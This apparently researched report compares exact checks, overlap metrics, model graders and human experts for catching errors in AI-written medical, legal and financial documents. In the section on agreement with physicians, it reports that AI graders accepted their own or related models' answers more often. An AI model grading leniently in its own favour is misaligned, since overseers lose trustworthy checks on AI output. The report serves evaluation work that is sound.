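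Court databases have gaps. About 10% of the real citations in Liu and colleagues' test set used identifiers from the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis, which CourtListener cannot look up. A lookup that treats "not found" as "invented" would flag all of them. Liu and colleagues also had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name was 1.2% for the best model, from mid-2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If 10% of the good citations used Westlaw or Lexis identifiers, the lookup would flag about 12 bad citations and 99 good ones per 1,000 at the lower error rate, and 66 bad and 93 good at the higher rate.

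A second search can clear many real citations that the lookup could not find. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents on 132 of these, giving them web search as well as CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 flagged 14. A "not found" result is therefore better treated as a reason to look elsewhere than as a fail.

Company filings contain mistakes too. *FinAuditing* (2025) tests whether AI models can find incorrect tags, relationships between items and values in filings. VeriFin takes every figure from the tags, so a wrong tag could make it reject a correct answer or accept one that repeats the filing's mistake. VeriFin's test on the 600 questions could hardly have revealed such errors, because the reference answers came from the same filings.

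### True fields in false claims

The hardest failures for an exact check to catch are those in which every field is correct. For example, someone could write that Apple's operating expenses "fell to $62,151 million" in 2025. The figure matches the accounts, but expenses rose from $57,467 million the year before. Similarly, a dose can be within the permitted range for a drug that the patient shouldn't be taking.

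In law, this failure occurs when a real case is cited for something it does not say. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but attributed to it a quotation that does not appear in the opinion. A lookup would pass this citation because the case exists and the volume and page are correct.

To test whether AI models could do better, Verma altered real citations and gave the models the text of the cited source. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma substituted an unrelated case. When only the page number changed, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs, often accepting a page because it was on the right topic. Looking up the case would catch neither kind of error, since every cited case exists.

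Fixed code that has the text of the opinion can go beyond a lookup and search for the quoted words, which would have caught the *Zubulake* quotation. The search must allow for legitimate changes, because lawyers put altered words in square brackets and publishers differ over spellings such as "factchecking". The search can't tell whether a genuine quotation supports the argument.

Fixed rules can also check page numbers in principle, but the data are often missing. In Liu and colleagues' study, about 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5, the agent that caught the most errors, found every invented case and every wrong case name, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. The agents also found more than ten mistakes in briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, including "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460", which a simple lookup would probably have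 caught.

### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Developers also use fixed code to compare an AI answer with a reference answer written in advance. This measures how closely the answer resembles one acceptable text, without looking up any fact. Exact matching works when only one answer is right, and Anthropic gives a company's third-quarter revenue as an example. With longer answers, exact matching rejects valid paraphrases. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that exact matching often misses shades of meaning.

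Word-overlap scores are meant to be less strict than exact matching. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines the fraction of each text it makes up into a score from 0 to 1.

ROUGE-L can score a dangerous error far above an accurate warning. If the reference is "The patient is allergic to penicillin", the sentence "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" scores 0.92 because it contains all six reference words in order. "Avoid penicillin: it gave her hives" scores 0.17 because it shares only one word with the reference.

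In a recent medical study, these scores followed expert judgement only loosely. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, had three specialist physicians rate the accuracy of seven models' answers to 25 questions. They then used the answers from GPT-4, the best-rated model, as references for scoring the other six. On a scale where 1 means a score ranks the answers exactly as the physicians did and 0 means no relationship, ROUGE-L reached 0.33, BLEU 0.36, and BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of words, 0.41. GPT-4 as a grader reached 0.76, though it had the advantage of comparing the answers with its own.

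*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* also found low correlations with expert scores, which it attributes to a reference being only one of many good summaries. The reference may also be a poor target. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), most of the facts in the physicians' summaries had no identifiable support in the records the AI models received. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how well its summaries reproduced those unsupported facts, but at only 0.10 with how well they reproduced the supported ones. A developer who chose a model by ROUGE-L could therefore reward correct guesses at unsupported facts.

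Results in law are similar, although the comparison there is often with a model grader instead of experts. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal answers, the correlation between ROUGE and a model grader's scores ranged from 0.69 on one set of answers to 0.25 on another. Two of the models in *Beyond Case Law* had fairly high ROUGE-L scores, but the model grader gave them only 14% and 18% for correctness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports overlap scores only as supporting signals, since they measure resemblance "rather than legal validity".

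The scores match expert judgment more closely on some kinds of text. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) compared BLEU and ROUGE-L with clinicians' rankings of dental scan reports and found correlations with magnitudes of 0.53 to 0.56. Such reports probably vary less in wording than answers to patients' questions do. The study still concludes that safety and correctness need expert scoring.

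Even a high correlation would not make these scores suitable for a gate, because a score can rank most answers well and still pass the letter with an extra "not". The scores also need a reference letter, which a gate doesn't have. If the clinic already had a correct letter for each patient, it wouldn't need the AI system to write one.

### Checks worth running whatever the stakes

An exact check against facts costs almost nothing to run, so whether it is worth using depends mainly on its false alarms. In the invented clinic, the exact check missed 80% of failures, but by the break-even formula it was still better than no check once a missed failure cost more than about $5.

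The citation lookup is also worth using, despite its many false alarms. Suppose a clerk needs $10 worth of time to find each unresolved citation in a commercial database, and the lookup catches every invented case and wrong name. If 1.2% of citations have one of these faults, the lookup pays for itself when each faulty citation would cost more than about $80. If 6.6% do, the threshold is about $14. A faulty citation in any court filing would cost more than either amount.

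On this reasoning, the following failures deserve an exact check in almost any organisation that faces them:

| Failure | What the code compares | What it will still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Required section missing or blank | The letter with a list of required sections | A section with false contents |
| Dose above the permitted maximum | Dose and frequency with a drug database | A permitted dose of the wrong drug |
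| Drug on the patient's allergy list | The drug with the list | An allergy that nobody recorded |
| Invented case or wrong case name | Name and citation with a court database | A real case that does not support the argument |
| Invented quotation | The quoted words with the opinion | A real quotation out of context |
| Total that does not match its parts | The total with the sum | A wrong figure that no sum includes |
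| Figure that differs from the filing | The figure with the tagged value | The right figure in a false sentence |

A large part of these checks' value is that an organisation can fill in the last column before the system goes live and assign the remaining failures to a model grader or an expert.

Broader rules need stronger justification. Alerts for loosely related drugs may prevent some reactions, but they add to the false alarms that lead prescribers to click past true ones. An organisation should count those false alarms before switching on such a rule.

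The misses are predictable only if the rule runs as its designers intended. An easy way to check is to put known errors into the installed system, as in the hospital test, and count how many it stops. A clinic could do the same with a few dozen letters, including some with doses in unusual units and some with no allergy section.

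## Model graders: which failures they catch and which they miss

Unlike an exact check, a model grader can read the whole sentence around a figure, but how much it catches depends heavily on the kind of failure. In an experiment on clinical notes, a simple model grader caught 84% of the errors that added or changed information, but only about 10% of those that left information out.

### What a model grader receives and returns

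The grader's prompt usually contains the output, the source it should agree with, and the criteria. For a clinic letter, these would be the draft, the consultation transcript, and an instruction such as "fail the letter if it contains a statement that the transcript does not support". Exam-style tests may add a reference answer. Without a source or a reference answer, the grader can check the output only against what the model learned in training.

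The developer also chooses what the grader returns. A yes/no verdict is easy to act on, but the prompt then fixes the threshold between pass and fail. A score from 0 to 10 lets the organisation move that threshold later, although the choice is limited if the model uses only a few of the scores. In one test by Fox and colleagues, a grader used only four different scores across 198 notes. G-Eval, a popular method, produces finer scores. As *RubriX* (2026) describes it, the model first expands the criteria into evaluation steps, and the final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns a letter a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 6, the letter scores 7.2.

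The grader can judge the whole document at once, with a question like "Is anything important missing?", or item by item, with questions like "Does the letter record the penicillin allergy?" A thorough item-by-item check might need 40 such questions. The developer also decides how much the model can reason, or work through intermediate steps, before it answers. Item-by-item checks and reasoning both raise the price, because vendors charge for the text a model reads and writes. A long rubric (a description of what earns each score) also raises it, because the grader has to process the whole rubric again for every output.

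### Added errors and missing facts

Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, tested whether model graders can detect omissions in AI-drafted clinical notes. They needed notes that were missing a known fact. They could not use clinicians' own notes as the answer key, because an audit by AI models found that all 98 notes it checked differed materially from their transcripts, on average seven to eleven times each. So the researchers had models list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match the lists, and then planted one error in each copy.

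The result was 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a flawed version of it. The main results use 495 of these pairs. In 293 the flawed note lacks a fact, and in 202 it contains an added or altered one. About 44% of the attempts to delete every trace of a fact failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

They then tested eight simple graders, covering every combination of three two-way choices. Each grader either checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also checked whether the note was complete. It returned either a verdict or a score, and it ran either once or eight times with the results averaged.

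The first measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the grader scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, one of the eight graders scored the note with the missing fact lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its paired discrimination for omissions was about 0.585 (0.27 plus half of 0.63). Across the eight graders, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

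These figures overstate how well the graders would perform in a real clinic, which never has a clean copy of the note for comparison. When the graders saw one note at a time, the simplest yes/no version flagged 84.0% of the notes with added or altered content. It flagged only 9.6% of the notes with a missing fact, close to the 8.9% of clean notes it flagged. Two graders that also checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes.

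The good results for added content probably overstate what a grader would catch in practice, because planted errors are more clear-cut than natural ones. On the 300 physician-labelled texts mentioned earlier, the best of the eight graders scored 0.83, compared with 0.94 on the planted errors. It caught 51% of the faulty physician-labelled texts when false alarms were held at 10%. That test was also harder because the grader had no transcript to check against.

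### Why an omission is hard to find

Since an omission leaves no faulty sentence to compare with the transcript, the grader has to work out what the note should have contained.

Fox and colleagues support this explanation with earlier evidence from AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine that gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models scored an average of 56.9% lower when the edit removed text than when it inserted text. Their scores recovered much of the loss when the testers marked each place where text was missing. A clinic can't do the same, because anyone who knew where to put the marker would already have found the omission. The weakness also seems specific to models, since physicians in another study caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

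The graders had the most trouble with omissions where the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but mentioned in the assessment. The best of the eight graders scored 0.53 on these, barely above chance. It is debatable whether such notes are failures, because someone who reads the whole note will usually find the fact, but a later reader who looks only under "allergies" will miss an allergy recorded elsewhere.

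### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

The graders flagged more notes of both kinds when asked about completeness as well as accuracy, and fewer when asked for a score instead of a verdict. Running a grader eight times helped the least, adding an average of 0.036 to paired discrimination on omissions. With the best setting for all three choices, the grader caught 8.3% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

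The researchers also reworded a grader that Composo uses in its own work. Its prompt included a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, and the share of omissions caught fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%, so the grader still missed about three in four. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions. This was the only wording change that improved detection without increasing false alarms.

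GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, did no better. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model review the errors, rewrites the prompt, and keeps the rewrite if it scores higher. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower in 47 new ones. Anyone who tunes a grader on a few dozen cases should expect some of the improvement to disappear on new cases, and should set other cases aside to measure the loss.

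The winning prompt from an earlier run of the optimiser contained a more useful idea, which was to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. At first this achieved little, because the model could not follow the instructions properly with no room to reason and a limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) per answer.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

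Using the same prompt but allowed to reason, the grader caught 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of those graded critical. Its false-alarm rate was 6.2%. It ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two of the runs scored it below 10.

Fox and colleagues also built a pipeline that splits the work into separate calls:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
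2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the severity of the rest.
3. A third step checks whether each fact is present in the note, and looks again at any that seem to be absent.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline caught 24.6% of omissions, and 39.7% of the critical ones, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

When the researchers added the pipeline's list of facts to an ordinary grader's prompt but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.786. How the verdicts are combined also matters, because the pipeline checks about 38 facts a note and one missing fact barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, flagging those with a low average caught 7.6% of omissions. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts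 caught 20.6%, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple grader disagreed, without knowing which output came from which system, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician co-wrote the paper, and ten notes is a small sample.

The table compares the main designs on the same notes. The first two numeric columns give paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance.

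| Grader | Added or altered content | Missing facts | Omissions caught | False alarms | Price per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, accuracy only | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% | $0.004 |
| G-Eval | 0.890 | 0.568 | 26.8% | 12.5% | $0.008 |
| Hand-written prompt about omissions, with eight examples | 0.754 | 0.639 | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| Yes/no, accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
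| Optimised prompt with room to reason | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| Pipeline with the rule about critical facts | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

The pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, because an invention doesn't remove any real fact from the note. A clinic that used it would need another grader for accuracy. Both methods usually miss an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such omissions, the pipeline caught none and the optimised prompt caught four. The pipeline's price falls to about $0.14 a note if several notes come from the same consultation, since they can share one list of facts.

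The pipeline's flags are more useful because they name the missing fact. The optimised prompt returns only a number, so someone has to reread the note against the transcript. Suppose that rereading costs $15, looking up one named fact costs $10, and 1% of notes have a serious omission. By the cost formula, the optimised prompt is worth using once a missed omission costs more than about $260, and it is always cheaper than the pipeline above that point. If a missed omission costs $50,000, the expected cost per note is about $316 with the optimised prompt, $378 with the pipeline and $500 with no grader. This assumes that the person rereading the note finds the omission, which is less certain when they haven't been told what to look for.

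### Real notes and a second model

Both methods behaved very differently on notes from commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran them on 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which their earlier audit had found nothing wrong. With thresholds unchanged, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others, while the optimised prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out more than one fact, so there was more to flag in both groups. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the audit missed.

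After the researchers reset its threshold on these notes, the optimised prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with a 5.2% false-alarm rate. The right threshold also depends on the scribe. At the original setting, the prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products, so a clinic can't safely adopt a threshold from a publication or another clinic.

The choice of model may matter as much as the grader's design. The main results all come from one model in OpenAI's GPT family, and the eight simple graders could not reason before answering. When Fox and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the plain prompt for scoring accuracy and completeness, it caught 19.9% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the same prompt, the GPT model had caught 4.7% with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. Flagging every note that Gemini scored below 10 caught 44.9% of omissions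 with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. That is a larger share than either elaborate method caught on the main test, and it took a single model call.

Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the reasoning made the difference. Reasoning also helped the GPT model detect omissions, raising paired discrimination with the plain prompt from 0.570 to 0.670, but it helped more with added content, so the gap between the two kinds of error grew. Newer models may miss fewer omissions than any of these figures suggest, but the gap has appeared in two model families and seems more likely to persist than any particular miss rate.

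### Completeness with no source to check

A grader's task is even harder without a transcript. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model graders could tell when a chatbot's answer to a patient left out something important. They used three models (Llama 3.3, a medical model called OpenBioLLM, and GPT-5 Mini) with rubrics ranging from a three-point scale to a checklist written for each question.

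A grader's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 540 clinician-labelled answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, the graders' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. On 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a larger benchmark, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a clinic would have had to send clinicians 90% to 92% of all answers, which is no better than picking answers at random.

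The HealthBench result is less secure because another model, GPT-4.1, produced the reference labels by applying criteria that clinicians had written. The checklist graders used the same criteria and reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 there, but DeLucia and colleagues excluded them because the labels and the verdicts came from nearly the same procedure. A buyer who sees a very high figure for a model grader should ask whether a model also produced the reference labels.

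Adding examples to the prompt made the graders flag far more answers. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, Llama's miss rate fell from 96% to 53%. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a shift in threshold, but the AUC results are more mixed. In this setting, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

### A correct flag for the wrong reason

Even when the grader and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they identified the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. These shares are approximate because GPT-5 Mini made the comparisons. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician listed a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

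This matters whenever someone acts on the grader's explanation. In the invented clinic, the model grader catches 60% of failures, and a clerk looks up the fault it names. If 30% of those flags name the wrong fault, the clerk will deal with the named fault and release the letter with the real one still in it. The whole process would then miss about 58% of failures instead of 40%.

A study of real patients shows a similar gap between noticing that there is a problem and identifying what it is. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, look for unsafe prescribing in the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. A clinician then judged the model's findings. The task resembles grading, although the model was reviewing people's decisions rather than AI-written text.

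The model flagged all 206 patients whom the clinician considered to have a problem, a miss rate of zero. It also flagged 12 of the 71 who had none, a false-alarm rate of 17%. It identified the problems fully and correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it also proposed the right action in only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, its review was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

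The miss rate of zero is probably too low. The clinician saw the model's findings while judging each case, which makes it easier to agree with them and to overlook what the model missed. When Normand and colleagues ran the model again, it repeated its flag for a flagged patient only 96.4% of the time, so we would expect a second run to miss about seven of the 206.

Most of the model's mistakes came from misreading the situation, and only 14% were factual errors. For example, it treated a patient's prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril as an accidental duplicate, although the doctor had combined them because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. It also misidentified the contents of a brand of heart medicine three times, an error that a lookup in a drug database would prevent. The clinician judged that over 90% of the mistakes would have caused at most mild harm if someone had acted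 on them.

This result is still encouraging for an organisation that mainly fears missed failures. A grader that flags almost every problem is valuable, even if it explains many of them badly, as long as a qualified person reviews each flagged record in full. Much of that value is lost if the reviewer checks only the stated reason.

### Agreement with physicians

The strongest evidence for model graders comes from short answers to factual questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five AI models each answer 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards for the German medical exam. Ten physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, using the flashcard's answer as a guide, and nine models graded the same answers.

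On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority of physicians almost as well as a physician did. Its kappa was 0.694, while individual physicians averaged 0.709 when compared with the other nine. Raw agreement was 87.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 88.3% for physicians. The other graders did worse, with kappas from 0.616 down to 0.327 for a small open model, so the result supports Gemini 3 Flash and not model graders in general.

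These agreement figures don't determine the miss rate. About 60% of the answers were wrong and there was disagreement on 12% of all answers, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to roughly 20% of the wrong answers. Flashcard answers are also only a few words long, so they have little room for the omissions that graders miss in clinical notes.

Philipp and colleagues also tested for self-preference, a tendency of models to favour their own answers. Five of the graders had answered the questions themselves, so the researchers compared each one's marks for its own answers with the average marks those answers got from models in other families. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often, by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the fifth accepted them 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured a related model's answers, by 4 to 12 points.

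Some of this may be general leniency, since a grader that accepts more answers than others do, whoever wrote them, would also look biased on this measure. Either way, a grader that is unusually lenient with the drafts it checks will probably pass more failures, which is a problem for a high-stakes gate. Choosing a grader from a different model family than the one that writes the drafts takes little effort and seems a sensible precaution, as long as the grader is otherwise as good.

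The graders almost never abstained from judging an answer, although both they and the physicians had that option. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and two of the best, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 answers. An organisation that tells its grader to abstain on doubtful cases should therefore check whether it does.

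### Whether the verdict follows the criteria

A model grader is useful only if its verdict depends on what the output contains. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the verdict may depend partly on the rubric, regardless of the output. They trained a classifier to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the output, and it did better than chance.

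That could be because some criteria are harder to meet, so Bagaria and colleagues ran two more direct tests. In the first, they had a model write one answer that met a criterion and one that broke it. The grader gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

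The second test is weaker than it looks because an unchanged verdict can be right. For example, an answer that doesn't mention aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". Also, the grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model that a high-stakes organisation would be unlikely to choose. But the first test is easy to repeat with any grader. A clinic can take 50 good letters, delete the allergy from a copy of each, and count how often the verdict changes.

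### Law and finance

The legal and financial studies described earlier are harder to apply because they tested narrower tasks. Model graders missed about 3% of wrong answers about statutes but more than a third of wrong numerical answers about company filings. The models Verma tested often accepted wrong page numbers.

None of these studies compared a model grader with lawyers reading whole filings or analysts reading whole reports, so they give a law firm or a bank much less evidence about model graders than they give a hospital.

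Graders are probably also weak at catching omissions in these fields, although the remedy may not work equally well in all of them. For a report on a company's accounts, a grader could list the main facts in the accounts and look for each one in the report. But if a legal brief leaves out a precedent that hurts its argument, the documents in the grader's prompt may not mention it either. The grader then has the same problem as one that judges a chatbot's medical answer without a transcript.

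### Whether costlier designs are worth their price

The RAND report by Dev and colleagues compared five ways of building a model grader. The simplest gave the model a single rubric and asked for a score. The others had a model refine the rubric, listed the items to check, split the criteria into smaller ones, or optimised the prompt automatically.

The single rubric did best, reducing the average scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. In several cases it was as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the criteria was consistently worse. Optimised prompts often fitted the artificial examples used to tune them but did badly on real ones, much like the prompt that Fox and colleagues tuned on 20 consultations. Listing the items had no consistent advantage, but it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

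RAND's advice to use a single rubric by default can be reconciled with the evidence that listing facts helps to find omissions. When "quality" is split into accuracy, clarity and completeness, the grader still has to work out what is missing. G-Eval, which works this way, did little better than chance at ranking notes with omissions. Listing the facts in a transcript, by contrast, gives the grader specific items to look for. RAND also measured the average gap between graders' scores and experts' scores, and a grader can do well on that measure while missing most of the rare failures. Dev and colleagues tested essays, biology tasks and attempts to get around AI safety rules, and they urge developers to validate graders against experts in their own field before using them.

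For high-stakes work, price is rarely a good reason to choose a simpler grader. If 1% of letters are failures and each missed failure costs $50,000, catching one more of every hundred failures is worth $5 a letter, more than ten times the price of the most expensive grader in the table. If each missed failure costs $500, the same improvement is worth 5 cents a letter, and the grader's price starts to matter. A better reason to start with a simple grader is that elaborate ones often catch no more failures. An organisation should pay for an elaborate grader only after it has caught more failures on the organisation's own documents, at a false-alarm rate its reviewers can handle.

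## Expert reviewers: how often they miss failures and why

The expert in the hypothetical clinic misses 30% of failures. In a test using AI-drafted messages to patients, real doctors missed about two thirds of the failures.

### Doctors checking AI drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a typo in a drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth draft attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they suggested diabetic ketoacidosis, a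 life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that 20 physicians failed to correct 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least one in five edited the message but left the error in. Counting edits is therefore a poor way to tell whether reviewers are reading carefully.

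Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. That is plausible, but no comparison group saw a different number of faulty drafts. The experiment was also small, and the physicians didn't know the patients, whereas a family doctor often would. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and failures are rarer in most real queues.

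If the clinic's expert missed two thirds of failures, paying $15 a letter for expert review would not be justified, however large the loss from a missed failure, because the model grader misses only 40% and costs five cents a letter.

### Doctors who start from a wrong answer

Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong AI advice makes doctors reason less well in a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from GPT-4o available. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70%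 of physicians in both groups did so.

The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a rubric covering their diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps. Those given faulty recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The lower score is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the physicians scored about 62% on the faulty ones, some 23 points below the other group.

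Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that this shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. The objection seems right, though limited. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares good advice with bad. Doctors might do just as badly if the same errors came from a textbook or a colleague. Testing for automation bias would require another group given the same wrong advice from a human source.

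The reason reviewers miss failures matters more for choosing a remedy than for an organisation that only wants to know whether they will catch one, where it makes little difference. If doctors trust machines too much, reminding them that the AI makes mistakes should help, but if any plausible wrong answer misleads them, they would do better to reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy of the first sort in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that had significant errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three AI models of different families. These physicians scored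 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The true benefit could therefore be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the traffic lights. The lights also depend on the models detecting the error. If the models fail to flag a missing allergy, as model graders often do, a green light might make the doctor less likely to look for it.

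### Proofreading radiology reports

Radiology reports are closer to clinic letters, since a specialist writes them for another doctor to act on. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 radiologists proofread 100 Chinese reports, half of which contained one or two planted errors. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 200 reports, half of which contained errors radiologists had made in their ordinary work.

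| Readers | Errors caught | False-alarm figure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 senior radiologists | 72–94% | 2–5% | Shen and colleagues |
| 4 attending radiologists | 66–70% | 4–8% | Shen and colleagues |
| 4 residents (in training) | 36–53% | 2–5% | Shen and colleagues |
| 2 senior radiologists | 78% on average | 0% | Zhou, Wei and colleagues |
| 2 junior radiologists | 80% on average | 1% | Zhou, Wei and colleagues |
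| 2 non-radiologists | 66% on average | 13% | Zhou, Wei and colleagues |
| 2 non-physicians | 38% on average | 17% | Zhou, Wei and colleagues |

These readers did much better than the physicians who checked patient messages, probably for several reasons. They knew their task was to find errors, and half of the reports contained one. Most of the errors were also visible in the report's text, such as a fracture listed in the left finger in the findings but in the right finger in the conclusion. Zhou, Wei and colleagues left out every report whose errors could be confirmed only by rechecking the scan. They also drew their sample from reports that someone had already corrected, so it probably contains few of the errors that nobody notices.

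Even so, the 12 radiologists in the experiment by Shen and colleagues missed about 35% of the errors overall. The best reader missed 6% and the worst missed 64%, a wider gap than the one between the clinic's model grader and its expert. Agreement between pairs of readers also varied, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.66. A clinic that assumes a single miss rate for expert review may therefore be badly wrong about the person who reads its letters.

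The table also shows that someone without medical training is a poor substitute for a doctor. The two non-physicians caught only about 20% of the omissions, compared with 72% to 75% for the radiologists. A clerk can check a fault that a grader has named, as in the invented clinic, but shouldn't be the one to read the whole letter for missing facts.

### Lawyers and financial checkers

Lawyers have long measured human review, because a lawsuit can oblige a company to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot gave two new teams of reviewers 5,000 documents from a collection that lawyers had already reviewed. Each team marked as relevant only about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked. The two teams agreed on about 70% of the 5,000 documents, but both marked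 only 28% of those that at least one team considered relevant.

Disagreement between reviewers doesn't show who was right. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared manual reviewers' labels with reference labels that senior lawyers had settled on appeal. Across five topics, the reviewers found an average of 59% of the relevant documents, ranging from 25% to 80%, so they missed about 41% on average.

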